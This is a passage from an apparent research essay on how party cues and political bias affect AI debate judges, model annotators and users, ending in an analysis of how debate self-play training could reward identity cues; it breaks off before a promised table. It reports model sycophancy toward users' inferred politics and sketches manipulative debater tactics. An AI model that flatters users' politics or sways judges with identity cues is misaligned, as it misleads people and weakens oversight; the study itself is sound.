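A politically slanted model can influence people who haven't been told about its slant. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, without telling them it might be biased. In one task, participants gave opinions on obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder. Democrats who talked to the conservative model became more favourable to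 the conservative positions than those who talked to the neutral one.

In the other task, people divided a city's spare money among four services, discussed their choice with the model and then revised it. The table shows the average changes, in percentage points of the budget, among people whose model opposed their politics.

| Participants and model | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
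|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

All eight changes went in the direction of the model's politics, but only four differed significantly from the changes people made after talking to the neutral model.

The slanted models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different subjects, such as citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices for the conservative model and fairness for the liberal one. This may be hard to recognise as bias because each point is reasonable to consider.

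These results conflict less with DiGiuseppe and Robison's than they first appear to. In both experiments, people moved towards a model that they had reason to see as an opponent, or would have if they had known its leaning. The strong warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect but left 72% of it, and Fisher and colleagues' participants received no warning. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes evidence that people resist opposing views less when they come from a chatbot, partly because they consider chatbots less biased than people. A warning takes away some of that advantage.

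One result counts against the idea that awareness of a model's bias protects people from its influence. When Fisher and colleagues asked afterwards, 54% of the people with a slanted model said it was biased, yet the model had influenced them about as much as it influenced the others.

However, the question was whether the model was biased, not whether it was biased against them, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning about bias had no effect either. Some people may also have noticed the bias only after the model changed their minds. The comparison included only about 100 people who had noticed it, too few to rule out a drop in persuasion like the one DiGiuseppe and Robison found. Because people weren't randomly assigned to notice, those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

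But knowing a model's leaning in advance doesn't always reduce its influence. He et al. showed people a list of each bot's news sources, such as Fox News for one and The Guardian for the other. Most people recognised the leaning, but it made little difference to how much they trusted the headlines. This may be because checking a headline is a narrower task than arguing about economic policy, and because the bots cited sources that people could inspect. People may also react differently to a leaning that a bot displays openly than to one that a warning describes as a hidden flaw.

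### Distrust of both debaters

A judge who distrusts both debaters equally is still less sensitive to the difference between a strong case and a weak one, because every argument carries less weight.

The earlier model of a judge's verdict can illustrate this. Suppose the chance of a vote for the licence is

1 / (1 + e^−(*f* − *g*)),

where *f* is the strength of the case for the licence and *g* is the strength of the case against it. Distrust multiplies a debater's strength by 0.72, to match the 28% loss in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. That figure comes from conversations without an opponent, so the results below are only an illustration.

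| Whom the judge distrusts | Equal cases (*f* = 3, *g* = 3) | Stronger case for the licence (*f* = 4, *g* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither debater | 50% | 88% |
| Both debaters | 50% | 81% |
| Only the debater for the licence | 30% | 71% |

When the judge distrusts both debaters, the result of an evenly balanced debate doesn't change, but a stronger case wins 7 percentage points less often. Distrust also gives the judge's existing opinion more influence, because the judge discounts what the debaters wrote but not what the judge's own party has said. If the judge starts with a leaning of 1 against the licence, the stronger case wins 73% of the time without distrust and 61% with it.

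The larger danger is that the judge distrusts only one side. A Republican judge who believes that AI models lean left may think the debater arguing for the licence is expressing the model's own view, while the opponent is only arguing an assigned position. In the table, this lowers the pro-licence debater's chance of winning from 50% to 30%.

Correcting for a model's perceived slant would make sense if the model argued better for the side it preferred. Carro and colleagues found some evidence of this in their 2025 debates on moral dilemmas and contested opinions. They first asked four models for their own views, and the models won more often when arguing for those views. But when another AI model compared individual arguments, it rated those *against* the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. Both results came from AI judges, so a human judge can't infer from them how much to correct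 for a model's preferences, or whether correcting would help.

The side a debater takes is poor evidence of what the model prefers. It is no evidence at all if the organisers assign the sides, and debaters who choose their own may choose the side the judge would like. When Carro and colleagues described the judge's values to the models, they often abandoned their earlier view for one that the judge would like.

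A model's preference could still show in how it argues. Carro and colleagues ran both debaters on Claude Opus 4.5 in their 2026 experiments on scientific and technological claims. They required each debater to argue a consistent position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same one. In a debate about licensing, a debater that kept conceding the other side's points would give the judge a strong hint about the model's own view. The experimental debates raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, so debates between two copies of one model can still help people, but a political slant matters less on questions of science.

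A debater can also bring up its opponent's perceived slant, perhaps by writing, "My opponent runs on a model that most Americans consider left-leaning." This may be true, as every fact about Altman in the strong warning was, but it is also true of the accuser if both run on the same model. A judge who doesn't know they share a model may distrust only the accused.

The opponent can point out that the accusation applies to both debaters, but this uses part of a turn and may not undo the damage. In the example where the case for the licence is stronger, the judge's distrust of both debaters raises the weaker side's chance of winning from 12% to 19%. A debater with a weak case can therefore gain by discrediting the model both debaters run on, and can gain more if the judge was already leaning its way.

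DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants could argue with ChatGPT, and those given the strong warning argued more. A debate's judge usually just reads, but the opposing debater supplies objections. A suspicious judge could adopt these without having to think of any, so distrust of one debater might reduce its influence more in a debate than it did in conversation. But a judge who has heard the opponent's best objections may have less need to rely on the model's reputation.

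To find out, researchers could show judges the same saved debate after different warnings, including the missing one that the model leans towards the judge's party. They could also tell a random half of the judges that both debaters run on that model and that the organisers assigned the sides. If this information weakens the warnings' effect in evenly balanced debates, the judges who weren't told probably distrusted one debater more than the other.

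## How language-model judges respond to party labels

The judge in debate training is often a language model because training needs far more verdicts than people could supply. Kenton and colleagues, for example, used a weaker model that voted eight times on each solution.

Debaters trained with a language-model judge learn whatever wins its votes, so its response to party labels matters even if no human responds the same way. A model could also stand in for human judges in research. Measuring a cue's effect precisely may require verdicts from tens of thousands of people, and a model could produce that many cheaply. However, researchers could learn about people from these verdicts only if party labels affected the model and people in the same way.

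### One statement, four Austrian parties

Researchers use language models to label political texts. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) tested whether a party's name changes the labels the models give. They repeated a 2018 experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, in which ten people read 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and marked each one as positive, negative or neutral. Some versions of the statements named no party, while others named one chosen at random, so that "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might begin "We Greens".

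Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the statements to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama models. Each model labelled every statement ten times without a party and ten times with each of the four parties. The table, calculated from the paper's estimates, shows how much a party's name multiplied the odds of a more positive label. A figure of 1 means no effect.

| Party named | People | Models |
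|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | 2.9 | 8.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | 0.45 | 0.06 |

People reacted only to the two parties at the extremes, while the models' labels also changed in response to the Social Democrats' name. The evidence on the People's Party is weaker because its effect on the models was statistically significant in only two of four analyses, and the estimate for people is too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size.

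Across all statements, the Greens' name made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to label a statement "positive", and the Freedom Party's name made them 17.2 points more likely to label it "negative". The effect was much larger on ambiguous statements. For a typical statement that the models would usually call neutral, the Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 45.6 points, from about 14% to 60%, compared with a 22-point increase for people.

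Part of this gap may reflect consistency rather than bias. Ten people disagree for many reasons, and random disagreement makes this kind of estimate smaller. Vallejo Vera and Driggers ran the models at a setting that minimises randomness and took the majority label from ten runs, so little random variation remained.

Using the party's name may be reasonable. A "modern and objective" immigration policy probably means something different to the Greens than to the Freedom Party. Cohen thought his students similarly used party positions to work out what a welfare policy meant. But a debate judge has several rounds of argument to read, so it should have less need to guess.

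### Newer models and other kinds of source

More recent models seem to rely less on a party's name when the text is clear. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash on the 2025 German and Dutch elections. The models read a short passage about a party's position and had to report that position to a voter. Replacing the party's real name with a label such as "Party A" made little difference to most scores.

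In a harder test, Peters and colleagues kept the party's name but replaced its position with that of its most distant ideological opponent. In the German experiment, the models' average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the 97% they achieved with the correct passages. The models generally reported what the passage said, even when it contradicted what they had learned about the party in training.

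The average score fell when the evidence was poor, to 86% when the passage was missing, 85% when it was vague and 80% when two passages contradicted each other. When the passage was missing, Claude and Qwen often noted this but answered from memory anyway. Of these conditions, contradictory evidence is the most like a debate, though a debate judge expects conflicting accounts. When passages conflicted in the German tests, GPT and Qwen often adopted whichever came first, but this didn't recur in the tests with Dutch parties.

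The models only had to report positions, and other AI models scored the results without a human check. Germani and Spitale (2025) studied a task closer to a judge's work of evaluating arguments in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. They asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model rated every statement under ten source conditions, including one with no source, which produced 192,000 ratings.

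When the prompt named no source for the statements, average agreement was above 90%. Agreement fell for all four models when the prompt attributed the same statements to "a person from China". On international relations, it fell by 24.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.2% for Grok 2 and 2.6% for o3-mini. Mistral's fall of 4.5% was not statistically significant.

DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence a rating of 85% when it came from "a person", but 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. A human judge might find the statement more credible for that reason, because the speaker is an unlikely messenger.

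This single case involves a Chinese company's model and a subject on which the Chinese government has an official line, so it may be weak evidence of how a model would treat a Republican senator who supports regulation. But it's a good reason to test unlikely messengers separately on model judges, because a quotation that helps a debater with people could hurt the debater with a model.

### The identity of the person asking

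A model's answers can also depend on who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave models political survey questions with different descriptions of the person asking. The descriptions ranged from a progressive Democrat to a conservative Republican, with researchers from left-wing and right-wing think tanks in between. As the description moved to the right, the answers moved steadily or almost steadily towards those of Republicans. The progressive description had less effect, partly because the models' answers were already close to those of Democrats.

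A description like this might affect a model because it reveals the person's group or because it suggests what the person thinks. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 13 models to comment on short invented news reports, each based on one of 450 policy dilemmas. The prompt described the user's political type, gave the user's opinion on the report, did both or did neither. Opinions given alone contained no deliberate clues to the user's identity, but those given with a description were written in the voice of that type of user.

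A panel of three AI models, two of which were also among the 13 being tested, scored the comments from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The table shows the gap between the effects of right-wing and left-wing signals on three of the tested models. A negative gap means the model moved away from the user.

| Model | Identity alone | Opinion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
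| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Across the 13 models, those more sensitive to users' identity tended to be less sensitive to their stated opinions, with a correlation of −0.76. A developer who tested Kimi only with stated opinions would conclude that it doesn't flatter users, and would miss its very strong response to their identity.

When the prompt contained both the user's political identity and the user's opinion, the combined shift was well below the sum of the two separate shifts. In some cases the identity outweighed the opinion. When a user described as a committed conservative gave a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost 7 points to the right, in line with the stereotype of conservatives rather than what the user had written.

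A reviewer looking for one-sided answers would also miss more of the shifts caused by a user's identity than of those caused by a stated opinion. With neither signal, the scoring models judged that 18% of comments treated one position as the only defensible one. This rose to 38% when users gave an opinion but only to 30% when the prompt gave their identity.

The exact effect sizes are uncertain, because the AI scores correlated only moderately (0.63) with human ratings in a check of 100 comments. It's also unclear how far the results apply to debate. The identity in the study was the user's, whereas a debater who writes "we conservatives" is describing itself. A model might infer from this that its reader is conservative too, but Fu and colleagues didn't test that. The risk is more direct when a developer tells a model which kind of voter it is judging for.

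### Experiments on partisan loyalty

Party cues may affect people partly through loyalty, but an ordinary language model belongs to no party. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models nonetheless reproduce the results of experiments on motivated reasoning, the tendency to reason towards a conclusion one already wants. The study repeated four political experiments, originally run with 8,558 people, on ten models. One was Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus's study of how party conflict affects opinions on oil drilling and immigration.

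The models read the same texts and answered the same questions as the original participants. Pate and colleagues then ranked the versions of each experiment by their effect on people and by their effect on models. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. In the study of party conflict, tau ranged from −0.26 for GPT-4o mini to 0.31 for Qwen2.5-7B. The highest value in any of the four experiments was 0.53.

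Many models also declined to answer. Only three of the ten gave enough answers to compare in all four experiments, and whether a model answered often depended on the information in the prompt. If this happened in a debate experiment, adding a party cue could change which debates received a verdict, and a researcher who dropped the missing verdicts would get a misleading estimate.

A more worrying result for judging is that models' opinions of a policy were less closely related to their ratings of the arguments than people's were. Two of the experiments asked for an opinion on the policy and ratings of the arguments on each side. Among people, the tau between the two was 0.79 in one experiment and 0.90 in the other. Among models, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in the first and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the second.

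The models may have matched people poorly because they have no party loyalty for a prompt to appeal to. Giving some models a demographic profile didn't fix the mismatch, but Pate and colleagues tried this on only one experiment, about fracking and nanotechnology. Several of the models were also small or old. A second group of people wouldn't have ranked the versions identically either, since some of the original groups had as few as 44 members.

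### The same debates with human and model judges

Carro and colleagues' October 2026 experiments on unfamiliar technologies, which involved 507 people and a range of models, are the most direct comparison between human and model judges. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

The table shows the percentage of model judges' answers that were correct before and after they read a debate. The judges received no instructions about what to believe.

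| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

All the changes except Claude's were statistically significant. People improved the most, but they also had the most room to improve. The models probably knew many of the facts from training, so they had little to learn from a debate but could still be misled by it.

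To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a false belief. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than ignoring the evidence.

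Combining judges' votes helped people more than models. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Among copies of Claude Sonnet 4, voting produced no significant gain, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven didn't help either. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so eight votes from a single judge model in training aren't independent, and a party label that sways one vote will probably sway the others.

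None of these debates included a party cue, but the results show that model judges can respond differently from people to the same arguments. This difference makes it harder to measure how much a cue adds to those arguments.

### Using a model in place of a partisan judge

On current evidence, a model judge can't replace a partisan human in a test of party cues. Whether it overestimates or underestimates a cue's effect probably depends on why the cue affects people.

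If people use the party's name to interpret a vague proposal, a model is likely to overstate the effect. The Austrian experiment suggests this, and so does *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), which compared human and model labels of political news. On strongly partisan topics, both sets of labels showed the same direction of relationship between an article's sentiment and its perceived ideology, but models without extra training exaggerated its size. Training the models on human labels brought their estimates closer to the human ones.

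If people follow a party out of loyalty, a model is more likely to understate or miss the effect. Its answers may also be too mild. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that all the models it tested on political stances moved strong judgments towards neutral, which could hide a cue's effect on people with firm views.

Running a model judge many times won't reproduce a disagreement between parties. If a cue moves Democrats and Republicans by 10 percentage points in opposite directions, a model that responds as Democrats do will show only the Democratic shift. Running it 50,000 times will make the estimate more precise but won't correct for the missing Republican shift.

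Swapping the party names shown to a model judge is still worthwhile when that model will supply the training reward, because the developer needs to know how that model responds. To predict how people will respond, I'd use models only for preparation, such as finding debates that look evenly balanced, and measure the responses of human judges who are Democrats and Republicans.

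## Why new questions of AI policy invite reliance on parties

A party cue would probably influence Democratic and Republican judges more in a debate about licensing AI models than in one about abortion. Most Americans have an opinion on abortion and know which side each party takes. Far fewer know what a licence for an AI model would require, and even people with firm political principles may not know whether licensing is a liberal or a conservative idea.

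At the end of 2026, neither major American party had a settled position on much of AI policy. Judges therefore had less of a party line to follow, but debaters could more freely choose which politician to present as speaking for a judge's party.

### Policies that are hard to place

Suppose a person judges a policy by averaging everything they know about it, with their party's position as one item of equal weight. If they know nine other relevant things, the party's position makes up a tenth of the average. If they know only one, it makes up half. A fact also helps only if the person can tell whether it counts for or against the policy. Someone may understand that a bill would raise sales taxes and cut income taxes without knowing who would gain from it.

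In *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* (2019), Dennis Chong and Kevin Mullinix tested whether party cues matter more when people can't place a policy on the left or right. They asked about unemployment benefits, preschool funding and the balance between sales and income taxes. Supporters of both parties recognised that cutting unemployment benefits was conservative and raising them was liberal. Democrats had trouble telling which tax option was more liberal, and Republicans had similar trouble with preschool funding. Party cues had less influence on views about unemployment benefits than on views about the two more ambiguous issues.

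Chong and Mullinix explain in an article for the London School of Economics that Democrats would support whichever side of the tax choice their party endorsed, until they learned that sales taxes are regressive, meaning they take a larger share of income from poorer people. Republicans likewise supported whichever side their party endorsed on preschool funding until they learned whose interests and values each side served.

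Tappin and McKay found that policy information weakens a party cue, and these results suggest which information weakens it most. Telling a judge that a licence would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations might weaken the cue only slightly, and much less than saying that only a few very rich companies would have to pay for the licence. Some judges, though, might use the detail about who pays only to work out which side suits their own group.

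### How stem-cell research became a party issue

Scientists obtain embryonic stem cells by destroying human embryos, and hope to use the cells to treat disease. In 2001, President George W. Bush considered banning government funding for this research, and Republican leaders were divided over the ban. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* (Nisbet and Markowitz, 2014) describes surveys from 2001 to 2003 in which religion had the most influence on people's support for funding, and party had no statistically significant effect once researchers accounted for other influences.

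Democratic strategists then made stem cells a theme of the 2004 presidential campaign, hoping to win over moderate Republicans. Between September and October, the share of registered voters who knew that the Democratic candidate, John Kerry, supported federal funding rose from 43% to 68%. People still knew little about the policy itself. Even among those who said they were interested in the debate, few knew that under 100 groups of embryonic cells qualified for federal money. After the election, party became a substantial predictor of people's opinions.

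The timing suggests, but can't prove, that voters followed their leaders. College-educated Democrats and Republicans already disagreed strongly in 2002, while those without degrees divided only after the 2004 election. Educated people may have noticed the cues sooner, or they may have had other reasons to disagree.

Nisbet and Markowitz also argue that people's general beliefs about science mattered more than their party. They combined eight surveys from 2002 to 2010, with about 8,000 respondents. Adding party to a statistical model raised its fit, on a scale from 0 to 1, only from 0.327 to 0.333, while adding beliefs about science raised it to 0.387.

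This comparison probably understates the influence of party, because the model included ideology, religion and views on abortion, all of which overlap with party. One of the questions about science asked whether research pays too little attention to society's moral values, and a person who objected to destroying embryos might well agree for that reason. But beliefs about science didn't simply follow party lines. Republicans made up 30% of the people most optimistic about science and 30% of the most pessimistic. A technical question can evidently divide the parties even when their supporters hold fairly similar views of technology.

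*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, tests the role of leaders more directly, in an experiment that gave Americans accurate or false information about a new vaccine. The false information made people think the vaccine was more harmful, and this effect did not differ significantly between the parties. A correction from party leaders reduced this belief only when the leaders belonged to the reader's own party, and it worked about equally well for Democrats and Republicans.

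The preprint concludes that years of messages from leaders explain the parties' disagreement over vaccines better than any difference in how their supporters process information. But a brief experiment can't reproduce those years of messages. The result also conflicts with Benegal and Scruggs's finding that corrections from Republicans about climate change persuaded Democrats too.

### Where the public stands on AI

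Early AI policy resembled stem-cell policy before 2004. *How new issues become polarized* combines a survey of legislators with case studies and finds broad support in both parties for AI regulation, including some of the more controversial kinds. It attributes this support partly to the lack of established party cues and fixed coalitions.

Some partisan differences over AI policy appeared early. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican officials supported regulation less than Democrats did in 2022 and 2023, although the two groups viewed AI's effects similarly. The gap seemed to be narrowing, and by 2023 most Republican officials supported some government regulation.

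Among the public, Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support around the 2024 presidential election. *Support for AI Development* (2024) offers only speculative explanations. Democrats may have disliked Elon Musk's growing association with AI, or people may expect more from a new technology when their own party is about to take power. Similarly, Chong and Mullinix describe how each party's supporters worry more about the federal budget deficit when the other party holds the presidency.

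The next table combines three polls from August to October 2026. The figure on speed comes from a poll of 2,140 adults by the research centre AP-NORC, which Labow (2026) describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The figure on data centres comes from a survey in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. The other figures come from an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

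| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| High risk that people can't make decisions without AI | 68% | 55% | 13 |
| High risk that AI increases economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 |
| High risk that AI causes human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Opposes building data centres in own community | 76% | 52% | 24 |

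Democrats are more worried than Republicans in every row, but Republicans are themselves divided. The gap between the parties is widest on inequality, which they have argued about for generations, and narrowest on whether people will lose the ability to decide for themselves, which has no such history. This fits Chong and Mullinix's finding that people form their own opinions on a policy when they can place it on the left or right.

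People can worry about AI in general without knowing which bill to support. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, a goal that both sides of a licensing debate could claim to serve. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found limited knowledge of AI, widespread pessimism about its effect on jobs, and substantial demand for government action. People who want the government to act but know little about the options seem especially likely to need advice.

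Voters may not want guidance on AI from a party. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) adds that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle AI better. Other September polls differed on which party had the advantage. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published a week later, reports a significant Democratic lead.

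Republicans and Democrats held similar views on regulating AI. Two-thirds of Americans in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey said the government had done too little to rein in AI, with almost no difference between the parties, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and government-designed safety tests.

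That agreement weakens when a question mentions foreign competition. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. A debater could therefore change how partisan a proposal sounds, without naming a party, by describing it as a safety rule or as a concession to China.

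### Disagreements among politicians

The most developed political dispute is over pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Pre-emption brings two conservative principles into conflict, because it can spare companies from regulation but takes power from state governments.

Trump's administration has pushed for federal pre-emption of state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the White House asked Congress the following March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But Republican senators had already helped defeat a stronger version in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case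 for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

Some Republicans in the states also oppose the White House. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, proposed a law requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House called it "unfixable" and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later, Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, though voters may have had other reasons to choose him. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, also opposes pre-emption. Politico's *Poll* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who thinks most Republican voters don't believe having no regulation is best.

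Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but they haven't agreed on a single plan for AI. The leading bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, began as a joint proposal from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws, and that Obernolte had not accepted the changes. Democrats also disagreed about whether to create a special committee on AI, which some incoming committee leaders saw as a threat to their authority.

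Mandatory audits divide the parties less clearly. Trahan's revision would require audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December panel where Fiefia said that Utah legislators were considering mandatory audits but wanted to avoid expanding government. The head of a technology trade group replied that lawmakers should first define what an audit would measure. Supporters of either party could share this objection because it was about method.

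Trump clearly opposes slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, but 54% of Republicans think AI is moving too fast. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a national ban on data centres, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*.

Data centres are the issue most likely to create a firmer party divide. Talking Points Memo reports that many Democrats campaigned against them in 2026, while Republican candidates had to choose between staying loyal to Trump and siding with angry local voters. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting the centres, though the Cato Institute notes that 21 of these were in Ohio and that some only changed local planning rules. The campaign resembles the Democrats' use of stem cells as an issue in 2004, except that most Republican voters also oppose data centres in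 their own communities, so Republican leaders have good reason not to defend them.

### Experiments with names attached

No published experiment appears to have randomly attached a party's name to an AI proposal, and the closest studies test something else, so nobody knows how large the effect would be.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by Marc Andreessen, an AI investor. But the statements differed, so voters may have been responding to what Hawley said rather than to his name. To separate the two, a researcher would have to attribute the same statement to each man.

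*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers told some participants that one party had used AI deceptively, then measured support for a moratorium on AI. The experiment tests how people react to a party's use of AI, not to its endorsement of a policy. A trial registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which was due to finish on 1 November 2026, varies which part of their identity people think about before they consider AI's consequences. It could show whether identity affects support for AI policies, but not how much an endorsement adds.

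### Supplying a cue when a party is divided

If Republicans disagree about pre-emption, a Republican judge has no party line to follow. The stem-cell surveys support this objection, because party had little effect on opinion while Republican leaders were split. A debater who reported that Republicans were divided would give the judge a reason to look at the policy instead.

But a debater doesn't have to describe the whole party. Someone arguing for pre-emption can cite Trump and someone arguing against it can cite DeSantis, and both would be telling the truth. A divided party therefore gives both sides of a debate an endorsement to cite, instead of just one.

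If both debaters cite a politician's endorsement, the cues may cancel out and leave the judge to weigh the arguments. But the cues will often be unequal, because most Republicans know Trump and few outside Utah have heard of Fiefia. An opponent may also argue about the policy without responding to the endorsement.

A debater can also create a cue from a company or a movement. Andreessen and his business partner each gave $12.5 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes candidates who favour strict AI rules. The network has one arm for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). A debater could cite a candidate backed by each arm as evidence that both parties support a proposal, and a judge who didn't know that the candidates shared a funder might give the two endorsements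 too much weight. The opposing debater could turn the judge against the same proposal by calling it "Andreessen's bill". Debaters can draw similar associations from disputes over biased models.

The association between a policy and a politician may be very loose. A debater could tell a Republican judge that a licence for AI models is "the first step towards what Bernie Sanders wants". Sanders's call for a ban on data centres doesn't show whether he supports licensing models, but the judge now has a politician from the other party to react against. The opponent can't call the claim a lie, because it is a prediction rather than a report of Sanders's position.

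Even a factual claim can be hard for a judge to check. In June 2026, it was fair to say that "Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote a bill to override state AI laws." Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that she and Obernolte published a draft that month that would have overridden state laws for three years. By late November the claim was badly misleading, because she wanted stricter state laws to stand. She had published only a summary of the new version, so even a diligent opponent couldn't have said exactly which laws would survive.

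Judges are less able to recognize false claims about a party's position on AI than on older issues. If a debater claimed that Republican leaders wanted to expand abortion rights, almost any American judge would notice the error. The same judge might accept either a claim that Republican leaders want mandatory AI audits or a claim that they oppose them. A judge can confirm one senator's statement with a single document, but might have to read statements from dozens of other senators to find out whether that senator speaks for the party.

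The opponent's best reply may be to say who would bear the cost, which is the kind of information that stopped Democrats from following their party on taxes. Economists can measure what share of their income poor families spend on sales tax, but nobody has yet observed whether an AI licence would mainly cost large developers, their smaller rivals or their customers. The debaters would have to argue about that too.

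## How debate training could reward identity cues

A debater could learn to cite political parties, or to write like someone from the judge's community, without anyone designing it to manipulate the judge. It only has to use such cues occasionally early in training and win slightly more often when it does. Training then makes the cues more common, as it would any other feature of winning speeches.

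### From a stray sentence to a habit

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes a method in which a model debates a copy of itself. At each of its turns, the model writes two different speeches for the same side, and the debate continues separately from each. When the debates end, a judge model outputs its confidence in that side's answer. A speech's reward is the judge's average confidence over all the endings that followed it. Training then makes the speech with the higher reward more likely and the other less likely.

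Suppose the model writes two speeches in favour of licensing AI models. Both make the same arguments, but one adds "Senate Republicans support this bill." The judge's confidence averages 54% after the speech with the endorsement and 50% after the other. With the settings Arnesen and colleagues used, training would push the model towards preferring the endorsement speech with a probability of

1 / (1 + e^−7(0.54 − 0.50)) ≈ 57%.

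Nothing in this calculation records why the speech did better. The model becomes more likely to write the whole speech, including the party's name.

In a single pair, a chance difference in the arguments could easily outweigh the endorsement, but such differences tend to cancel out over many pairs. If speeches with the endorsement have a 54% chance of winning each comparison, they will win more than half of 300 comparisons about nine times in ten. Arnesen and colleagues generated 7,512 pairs in each of two rounds of training.

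Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how far this kind of selection can go. They studied models that agree with a user's false beliefs, but their main theorem covers any feature of a model's output. They assume that training maximises reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. The trained model then writes a speech *y* with a probability proportional to

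π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)),

where π₀(*y*) is the speech's original probability, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and β is how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model.

If a cue always adds 0.04 to the reward, and speeches with and without it are otherwise equally good, training multiplies the odds that a speech contains the cue by e^(0.04β). The table shows the result for a cue that appears in 2% of speeches before training.

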